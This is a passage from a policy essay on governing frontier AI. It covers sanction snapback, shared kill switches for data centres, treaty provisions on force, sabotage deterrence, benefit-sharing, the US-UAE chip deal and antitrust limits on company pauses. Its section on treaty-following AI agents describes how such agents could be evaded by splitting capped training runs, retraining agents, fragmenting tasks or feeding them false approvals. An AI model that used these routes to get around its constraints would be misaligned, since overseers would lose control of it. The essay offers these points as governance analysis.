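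The procedure was also lopsided. Iran could have notified the Council too, but the only result would have been sanctions on Iran. When the United States left, Iran's main remedy was to stop keeping its side of the deal. The E3 say Iran had to complete the dispute procedure first, and Iran Watch's *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism* finds that the text appears to support them. Iran replies that the E3 had in effect left the deal themselves and so lost their right to use snapback (IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*).

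An AI treaty could still use the Iran deal's method of restoring sanctions automatically. If the United States lifted its limits on chip sales to China, the limits could return two days after a complaint unless both governments voted to keep sales open. The treaty would also need smaller penalties for smaller breaches, monitors whose appointment nobody could block, and a penalty for the United States if it broke the agreement. It should leave out the Iran deal's protection for contracts signed before sanctions returned, because a buyer planning to cheat could otherwise order several years' supply of chips in advance.

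### Shared power to stop a data centre

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body could pause a training run that alarmed it, and a facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify how it used its chips (MIRI). Both measures would depend on the host state's compliance. The shutdown switches proposed for a joint AGI project would go further by letting other governments stop the machines directly.

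Deciding who should hold the power to switch off a party's data centres would be difficult. If party A could switch off party B's data centres on its own, it might threaten to do so in a quarrel over tariffs, even though B's banks and hospitals might depend on them. If A needed B's consent, the power would be useless because B could refuse.

Bostrom's idea of giving keys to several governments could avoid both problems. Suppose A, B and three other states hold keys, and B's data centres run only while at least three of the five send signals. A cannot stop the machines alone, and B needs at least two other keyholders to keep them running. B would have to trust the choice of the other three states, and for the bargain to be fair, A's data centres would need the same arrangement.

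The main advantage of a switch is that its effects are mostly reversible. If A suspects a dash, the key-holders could halt B's machines for a few days while inspectors investigate, and a mistaken halt would cost money but kill no one. But B controls the building and would have strong reason to bypass the switch during a real dash, so the scheme depends on tamper-resistant chips.

### Article XII and the use of force

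Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues explicitly permits military action, which most treaties don't mention. It calls these measures "Protective Actions" and allows them only as a last resort. A member may act if it has credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty's rules, or is about to. It can sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy a facility.

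Except in emergencies, before attacking, a member must try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attack must be necessary and proportionate, must limit harm to civilians where practical, and must not aim at conquest or regime change. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions, and the Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards.

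The attacker itself thus judges the evidence, and the review has the same weakness as Article XI. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre by mistake, it could veto a finding that it had acted wrongly. China also seems unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate in that case.

The legal basis is doubtful too. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies when "an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. A training run that might produce a dangerous model months later is much harder to fit into either category. States that joined the agreement might agree among themselves to tolerate such strikes, but they could not take away the Charter's protection from a state that never joined.

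Scher and colleagues reply that states will act to protect themselves whatever a treaty says. They think a treaty that says so explicitly strengthens deterrence and can include safeguards against abuse. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly created by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in June 2025.

These cases support their claim that states use force anyway, but they also show that force can ruin verification. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq just before the 1998 bombing and did not return until 2002, and inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the 2025 strikes. A strike on a data centre could do the same, because bombs would destroy the chips but not copies of a model's weights stored elsewhere.

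### Would states sabotage a bid for dominance?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that such threats will arise even without a treaty. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

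*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that no rival could trust a promise not to do so. Frontier AI is also easy to attack, since its data centres are too large and hot to hide underground, many laboratories have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore expect each state to threaten to sabotage any rival that appears close to dominance, and to hold back from seeking dominance itself because it expects the same treatment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible escalation from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories.

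Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make this situation safer by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside them. They most want to deter fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human help.

Critics doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and that AI development has no equivalent. Companies are automating their research gradually, so nobody may notice when the process is complete. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, adds that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections suggest this would take months to years,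 and that vague red lines can deter, as they do for cyberattacks on the American power grid.

Another objection is that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose that stopping is worth 0 to a state, winning is worth 10, and its rival has a 90% chance of sabotaging the project. If sabotage leaves the state with 0, racing is still worth 1 on average, so the threat does not deter it. If sabotage leaves it with −2, racing is worth −0.8 on average and the state should stop. An agreement could help because a state that raced would also lose the chips and other benefits it received for complying.

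Escalation is the most serious worry. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states cannot see each other's progress well enough to know when to act, so a government might attack a harmless project or let a dangerous one continue. Hendrycks and Khoja say any race to superintelligence carries this danger and clearer communication would reduce it. They are partly right. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of war, but still treats escalation as a real drawback of deterrence. It also predicts that deterrence will be temporary, since better hardware and algorithms would make dangerous projects harder to stop.

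Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat can deter even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack. They are right about deterrence, but after a data centre fails, its owner may blame the wrong country or mistake an accident for sabotage. Article XII reduces this risk by requiring the attacker to identify itself once security permits.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, that sabotage would be self-defence, and that international norms will adapt. Their answer may be a good argument for changing the law, but it does not make sabotage lawful today.

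Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to agreements, because governments that fear sabotage have a reason to accept inspection. Inspection would make deterrence more accurate. But inspectors would also learn where to strike, so each government would have to believe that the other preferred the agreement to a successful first attack.

### Treaty-following AI

Force and sanctions are used after a breach starts, or at best just before. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes to prevent some breaches by changing the AI agents that governments use. These agents would carry out their government's instructions loyally, except where an action would violate a particular treaty, called an "AI-guiding treaty".

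Suppose an official in B asks an agent to schedule a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the cap. The agent checks the treaty and refuses. The official then asks for five runs of 4 × 10²⁴ operations, each continuing from the last. An agent that followed only the treaty's literal words might agree, because each run is below the cap, even though together they produce the same forbidden model.

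Much would therefore depend on how the agents interpret the treaty. They could apply the Vienna Convention's rules, which require them to read it in good faith and in light of its object and purpose. On that reading, the agent should probably refuse the five runs as well. The parties could also write special rules of interpretation and appoint arbitrators to settle doubtful cases. This would help in an honest dispute, where A's agents and B's agents might otherwise follow different versions of the same rule. The parties would still have to decide how certain an agent must be before it refuses, since a military commander would not want an agent that stopped work at every slight doubt.

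If an AI agent broke a treaty by mistake, its government would be responsible. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that international law should treat the agent's acts as the state's own, and that the agent doesn't need to be a legal person.

AI agents could let a government make a promise that its own future officials would find hard to break. If agents did most of the work in its ministries and armed forces, a leader who wanted to cheat would have to replace them with other agents or people. Rivals could check how the agents were built, so they might need to see less of what the agents were doing, which could ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Promises of future benefits might also be more believable if agents handled the payments or granted access to models.

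But A would have to verify that B really used the approved agents. Certificates signed by chips might help on declared machines, but they could not reveal an unrestricted agent running on hidden chips. B might also retrain an approved agent to ignore the treaty. And because an agent can judge only the facts it has, B might divide a forbidden task among several agents so that none saw the whole, or falsely tell an agent that the Council had approved the work.

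The proposal also covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later. Since companies do most frontier training, a cap on training would require their agents to follow the treaty too. For now the idea seems better suited to conduct that governments control directly, such as cyberattacks on power grids. Even there, it would do more to prevent small or unauthorised breaches than an attempt to gain dominance, because a government determined to win would first replace the agents that follow the treaty.

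## What would countries without frontier AI get?

If the United States and China capped training runs, a country outside the agreement could rent land and electricity to a company that wanted to exceed the cap. Its customs officers could ignore smuggled chips. Its engineers could copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. Its government could lawfully refuse to recognise the new institution and turn away inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that misuse of AI in poorer countries might threaten rich ones, much as lapses in biosafety do.

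The leaders would therefore need help, or at least tolerance, from many countries that have no frontier training to cap. Benefit-sharing is the usual way to seek it. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three approaches: sharing resources, access and profits. A government might also want a role in developing AI, protection from attack, or votes.

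### What the leaders could offer

| Offer | Can the giver take it back? | Does it spread dangerous capability? | Is it credible once the giver is far ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Online use of a model** | At once | Little, if the provider blocks misuse | No |
| **A copy of the model** | No, but it can withhold later versions | Yes, if the weights leak | Only for that copy |
| **Chips** | No, but it can stop new deliveries | Yes | Only for chips already delivered |
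| **Yearly payments** | Yes | Little | No |
| **Money in advance, or shares** | Only if it controls the bank or the courts | Little | Fairly |
| **Training and research posts** | It can end the posts but not the skills | Yes, if people learn frontier methods | Only for skills already learned |
| **Security guarantees** | Yes | No | No |
| **Votes** | Not lawfully, but it can ignore the institution | No | Only while it needs the institution |

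A benefit that the giver can cut off gives the recipient a reason to keep its promises. It also leaves the recipient vulnerable, since the giver may cut it off even when nobody has broken a promise.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares two ways to give countries access to a model. Foreign users could connect to a central model, or a licensed organisation in each participating state could receive a copy, adapt it and sell access locally. A local copy is much harder to withdraw, but also harder to protect. If 30 organisations held copies and each had a 1% chance of a leak every year, the chance of at least one leak within five years would be 78%.

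Computing power poses a similar problem. *Democratising AI* (2023) warns that limits on computing power can help prevent misuse, so anyone who distributes large amounts of it should weigh the risks first. A shared public facility could supply computing power without handing over the chips. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that development banks help pay for such facilities, and that users be able to move their work from one facility to another. Being able to move would reduce the disruption if one supplier withdrew, provided that another was willing to take over.

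Paying countries to stay out of frontier AI spreads little capability, but a yearly payment is easy to stop. Suppose country A pays country C $10 billion a year not to train frontier models, because C's restraint is worth $30 billion a year to A. If A later pulls so far ahead that C's restraint is worth only $2 billion a year, A would have reason to stop paying, and by then C could not catch up. *Treaty-Following AI* describes this fear among states that lag in AI. A could instead put $250 billion into a fund at the start, which would pay C $10 billion a year at a 4% return. C would still have to consider where the fund kept the money, because a government there could freeze it, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

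Taxing AI depends less on promises. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) points out that countries with the chips and AI companies can tax them, while countries that rent computing power cannot. A tax on use would let a government collect revenue from the AI its residents buy, without needing the leading AI country's goodwill. But AI companies could leave its market, and Trump has threatened tariffs against countries that tax American digital services.

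Security guarantees have a poor record. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine could not get the weapons back, and the promise had depended on Russia's restraint. A country that gave up its AI programme in return for a similar promise would be in much the same position.

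### Where the bargaining power lies

The countries that supply the chip industry can demand the most. Besides ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese firms make most of the light-sensitive coatings used to print the finest circuits. If these countries stopped supplies, existing chips would keep working, but AI developers would lose much of the computing power they expect to gain. If the total computing power of chips sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold annually, next year's chips will provide about one and a half times as much as all earlier ones combined.

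These countries would find the threat hard to carry out. They depend on American protection, and ASML's best machines need light sources from San Diego, so Washington could retaliate. They would also have to act early, before AI helped the leader replace their products.

Countries without frontier AI have so far joined American arrangements without securing much. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, is built on a non-binding declaration. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the initiative had 24 signatories by June 2026, including the Netherlands, and that Taiwan had endorsed its principles separately. It also reports that many signatories want reassurance about access to American frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Signatories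 with essential factories could reasonably ask for a written commitment to that access.

Countries with cheap energy have less bargaining power than countries that make advanced chips, because more places can supply electricity. A country gains some leverage once a data centre is built on its territory, since it could seize the building. But the chips inside soon become outdated, and a government that seized them would struggle to buy more.

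### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to trade chips for investment and security controls. The agreement included a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. Only large American cloud companies and approved providers may use its computing power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

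The UAE promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. If it completes the campus, it will have to build or finance another 5 gigawatts in the United States. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE also promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to stop anyone from diverting American technology. The same document ties the agreement to a ten-year Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion. A joint working group would monitor progress (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, 2025).

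Neither of those accounts gives the number of chips the UAE would get. Malay Mail (2025) reported a draft under which it could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, possibly until 2030, with 100,000 a year going to G42, an Emirati AI company. Deliveries began more slowly. In October 2025 the US government cleared exports only for American companies in the UAE, not G42 (Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*). In November it approved chips for G42 equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, subject to security and reporting conditions (Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025)).

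Since 10 July 2026, an American rule has allowed the UAE's government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. But according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless American officials extend it. To keep it, the two must become American companies by then or apply again. The rule also cites the UAE's help in the war against Iran, and Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes the UAE's growing role in American strategy there. Access to chips has therefore come to depend partly on a conflict unrelated to AI.

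G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, has made a series of concessions. It removed equipment made by China's Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and it later agreed to build a system that would let American officials check who was using its chips. Its executives have now held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. TNW argues that American ownership would turn a licence into a property right. But that right would belong largely to the new owners, and Abu Dhabi would have given up control of the company to get it.

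*Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (TradeArabia, 2026) reports that the campus's first phase was due to start operating before the end of 2026. In November, American lawmakers were pressing to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Gulf governments worry about delays to further export approvals after the fall of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

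The UAE has something closer to a permission than a negotiated right. The US Commerce Department issued the July rule without advance public comment and could tighten it just as quickly. The published terms do not limit what anyone may train on the chips, so the deal does little directly for AI safety. But it shows that a company will let a foreign government monitor its data centres in return for chips, and a treaty could use the same exchange to check compliance with a training cap.

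### What governments asked for at the UN

Few countries can offer the United States $1.4 trillion. More than 150 have no AI computing hub, according to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), and 118 had no part in existing international initiatives on governing AI.

The UN Global Dialogue gave these countries a place to say what they wanted. It received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first session in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Secretary-General Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries. The UN's scientific panel found that the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops as well as unequal access to it, so cheap subscriptions to American or Chinese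 models would not close the divide.

Camelli and de Mooij propose regional hubs, shared computing power, datasets in many languages and a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme. These match what governments asked for, but a voluntary fund would not guarantee continued support, because donors could stop paying. The UN did not give the Dialogue new money from its regular budget.

China has tried to meet some of the demand. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in a discussion at the Brookings Institution, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, saw few clear commitments in it and noted that few African countries had signed. They thought China had done more to build capacity by publishing models that anyone can download. Nobody can take back a published model, which makes it the most dependable benefit a poor country can get,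 but also the hardest to reconcile with a treaty that limits dangerous capabilities.

### A bargain among the powerful

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a moral argument that everyone should share AI's benefits because everyone bears some of its risk. It adds that many international agreements work more like deals. The Nagoya Protocol, for instance, in effect gives countries benefits in exchange for their genetic resources. In a deal, a country gets benefits for what it can withhold. Malawi has no chip factories and no rival AI programme to give up, so it would get little, even though a global catastrophe would kill Malawians as well as Americans.

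A bargain of this kind gives existing power imbalances legal force. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) stresses that countries develop and govern AI within these imbalances. Generous benefits would not change who decides how much danger is acceptable. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people. If they received four-fifths of the income from advanced AI, their people would gain 16 times as much per head as everyone else, but a catastrophe would harm each person equally. If people elsewhere would accept a 0.5% risk for their share, the two powers, weighing gains and losses in the same way, would accept 8%. Even if they negotiated in good faith, they could impose a risk that most of humanity would refuse. A government's seat in the negotiations also doesn't guarantee its people a say, especially under a dictatorship.

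*Treaty-Following AI* argues that treaties have a better claim to legitimacy than rules written by AI companies or a single state alone, because governments at least consent to treaties. But that consent covers only the states that join.

A more practical reply is that a small agreement can come first and widen later, as the world trade system did in growing from 23 members in 1947 to 166 now. If two governments agreed on a cap that cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, outsiders would be safer than if everyone waited for 193 governments to agree, even though 8% is far more than they would have chosen.

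An agreement can gain members without sharing power more widely. Nearly every country has joined the NPT, but it still recognises only five nuclear-weapon states. Latecomers may also face stricter terms. China negotiated for fifteen years to enter the world trade system and accepted special conditions that did not apply to the founders. A small AI agreement would have a better answer to the objection if its first text set the conditions for joining, new members' voting rights and a date for revising the founders' privileges. Promises to settle these matters later would have the same commitment problem as promises of money.

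Another reply is to fix some human rights as a floor that no bargain may lower. Treaties are already limited by peremptory norms, such as the bans on genocide, slavery and torture, but a floor for AI would need to include more rights, such as privacy and free expression. It could also include a claim to benefits, since the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. China has ratified that covenant but not the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the United States has ratified only the latter. An AI treaty would therefore have to restate the rights it was meant to protect.

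Such a floor would stop two governments from trading away protections for foreigners, such as those against mass surveillance, but it would not give those foreigners a vote on the training cap. States also owe most human rights duties to people under their own jurisdiction, so a farmer in Malawi harmed by an American model might have nowhere to complain. The treaty could create a body to hear such complaints. It could also require members to publish the level of risk they had accepted and answer objections from non-member states.

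## Can AI companies bind themselves by agreement?

Before any treaty exists, the companies that train frontier models could restrain themselves through agreements with their rivals, their own government or their investors. A court can enforce a contract between two American companies, but two rival states have no such court. The same courts also enforce antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

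### What rivals already share

The Frontier Model Forum is the main body through which AI developers cooperate on safety. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about threats and weaknesses, but membership does not limit what they may train. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member.

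Antitrust concerns limit even this exchange. Chinese developers have been copying American models through distillation, training a new model on another's answers. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that distillation had helped to cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6. To stop it, companies would have to share evidence such as suspicious accounts and usage patterns. Meserole said that, because of antitrust law, members had been very cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's article was written by people who helped to shape a bill on this subject, so they have a stake in blaming the law. It acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating.

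OpenAI and Anthropic went a little further in 2025, when they tested each other's models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that they tested only models already on sale, and suggests they may have feared legal trouble from testing unreleased ones.

### Anthropic's offer and the employees' petition

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so. Under these conditions, several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check the others. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

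Because "expect" is not a promise, a rival that stopped training the next day could not have sued Anthropic for continuing. But if Anthropic meant the offer, its main problem is doubt about whether rivals would stop too, and better verification could reduce that doubt. Anthropic saw little point in stopping alone, because that would only change which company was in front. A public appeal had already achieved little in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused.

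The petition that AI company employees signed in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has a narrower aim. Its 1,386 signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They do not ask any company to slow down now, and they do not say how much danger would justify doing so. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

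The petition's modest wording attracted powerful supporters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, Axios reports. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes an early count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the text was too soft because it referred to "emerging risks" when many experts fear extinction. Soares is right that the wording hides a large disagreement, though many of the senior signatories would probably not have signed a blunter text. Signing a petition to Washington creates no duty for the signatory's employer.

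In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning regardless of any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause risks being treated as illegal *per se*, because it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

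Felstead relies on two Supreme Court rulings. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games colleges could sell to television. The Court said that competitors' agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal *per se*, but it applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things. The NCAA still lost. AI companies would struggle to use the same exception, since none of them needs a rival's agreement to sell a model.

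The second ruling suggests that a pause might fail under the rule of reason too. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that cheap bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition produces better results. A company that defended a pause by saying that competition in AI is too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

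Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI companies, treating frontier AI as a special case because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers have to consider what it would owe if the court disagreed. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, so if a court found that a pause had cost customers $2 billion, the companies would owe $6 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials have decided not to.

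### Three versions of a pause

AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most detailed scheme for a joint pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. Work would resume once the developers had investigated the problem and met agreed safety standards.

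Suppose X, Y and Z are American developers, and X finds that its new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. What happens next depends on how the three companies have set up their agreement.

| Version | Why Y and Z would stop | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Public pressure and their own judgment | Low |
| **Run by an auditor** | Each has a contract with the auditor | Medium |
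| **Formal agreement** | They promised X, and X promised them | High |

In the voluntary version, X stops and announces why, and Y and Z each decide independently whether to stop. X has broken no law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. But Y may decide to overtake X, which the scheme was meant to prevent. X could also lose its legal protection if the three chief executives had privately promised one another to stop, because a court could find an agreement even if nothing was written down.

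In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead thinks that the promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, but that the other project would have to consent to the help, which could create an agreement to restrict output. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger for the promise, but doesn't specify who would estimate the odds.

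In the second version, X, Y and Z each sign a separate contract with an auditor, who tests all their models. If X's model fails, the auditor tells Y and Z to halt similar work. Felstead considers this easier to defend because the companies have promised nothing to one another directly. But a failed test at X still reduces what Y can sell. American courts have sometimes treated separate contracts with a common partner as a single conspiracy when each company signed because it knew its rivals were signing too. X, Y and Z would each have little reason to sign without knowing that the others were signing.

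A formal agreement would give each company a direct claim against the others, but it also carries the greatest risk of being illegal *per se*. American courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so if the agreement were illegal and one company broke it and raced ahead, the others could not make it stop or pay damages.

Antitrust law thus discourages the features that would make a pause hold. A company is more likely to trust a rival that has accepted a clear duty, reports its test results, lets inspectors in and faces a penalty for cheating. A plaintiff's lawyer could use each of these as evidence of an agreement and its terms.

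### Changing the law

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, could say that they will judge safety agreements by the rule of reason. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. They have since asked for public comments on a replacement, and several research groups have urged the agencies to cover AI in it. New guidelines would reassure companies about federal lawsuits, but would not protect them from suits by private plaintiffs or state governments. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance, though this often takes months.

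The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already comes close to what is needed. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow restrictions that are tied to a specific danger, limited in time and subject to review.

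A bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would do more. Its sponsors are two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber. The bill lists six kinds of risk, including theft by China and three other countries, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee AI or switch it off. Companies could share information about these risks, help one another reduce them and coordinate delays in developing or releasing models. They would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risks worse.

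The companies would also have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. This requirement is a sensible guard against cartels, but the leading company may find it hard to meet because a pause would also protect its position. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A jury might believe that Amodei was sincere and still doubt that safety was Anthropic's only purpose.

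The bill is modeled on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. Congress passed that law 20 months after the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidance on the subject. The evaluation group METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every four months. If that continued for 20 months, the tasks would become about 32 times as long.

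In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to set up a pacing framework immediately. They want it to be "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable", and both qualities raise the antitrust risk. Their appeal gives the companies no protection in court, but the legislators could try to change their own states' antitrust laws.

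Felstead would prefer Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold. Antitrust law would then hardly matter, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. The companies would no longer be bargaining with one another, though they would try to influence the threshold.

### Agreements with the government

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) test their main models before and after release. Officials would learn early about dangerous abilities, and the companies could draw on the government's knowledge of weapons and foreign threats.

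President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set out a wider, also voluntary, framework for early access. A draft from May would have given the government 90 days with a new frontier model before its release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump put off signing it after industry objected, and the final order allowed 30 days. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

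Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic suspended both models for all users, presumably because it could not easily separate American users from foreign ones. The controls lasted 18 days. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. The government had requested this after officials found abilities in the model similar to those that led to the controls on Anthropic.

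An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. Under such a system, a company needs permission to sell a product and is penalized for selling it without permission. No statute requires a developer to get permission to release an AI model, but after June, any developer that refused to cooperate risked losing its best product for weeks. The argument is persuasive because a company deciding whether to cooperate will consider what happened to Anthropic as well as the text of the order. However, two episodes are a small sample, and the government eventually let both companies release their models.

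Suppose a 30-day wait costs a company $100 million. If refusing to wait carries a 20% chance of an export order that would cost $1 billion, refusal costs $200 million on average. The company should therefore accept the wait even if the government offers nothing in return, and by the same reasoning it would accept nearly 60 days. Its consent is therefore poor evidence that the terms are fair, though the agreement may still be good policy.

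The companies have some bargaining power. They got the review cut from 90 days to 30, and the government needs their models for its own work and for competition with China. But their procedural protections are weaker than those under a licensing statute, which would normally give an applicant published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual court review of government agencies. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for binding rules in place of these arrangements, including compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against political favouritism.

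The administration has instead preferred another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President Vance welcomed the accord as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

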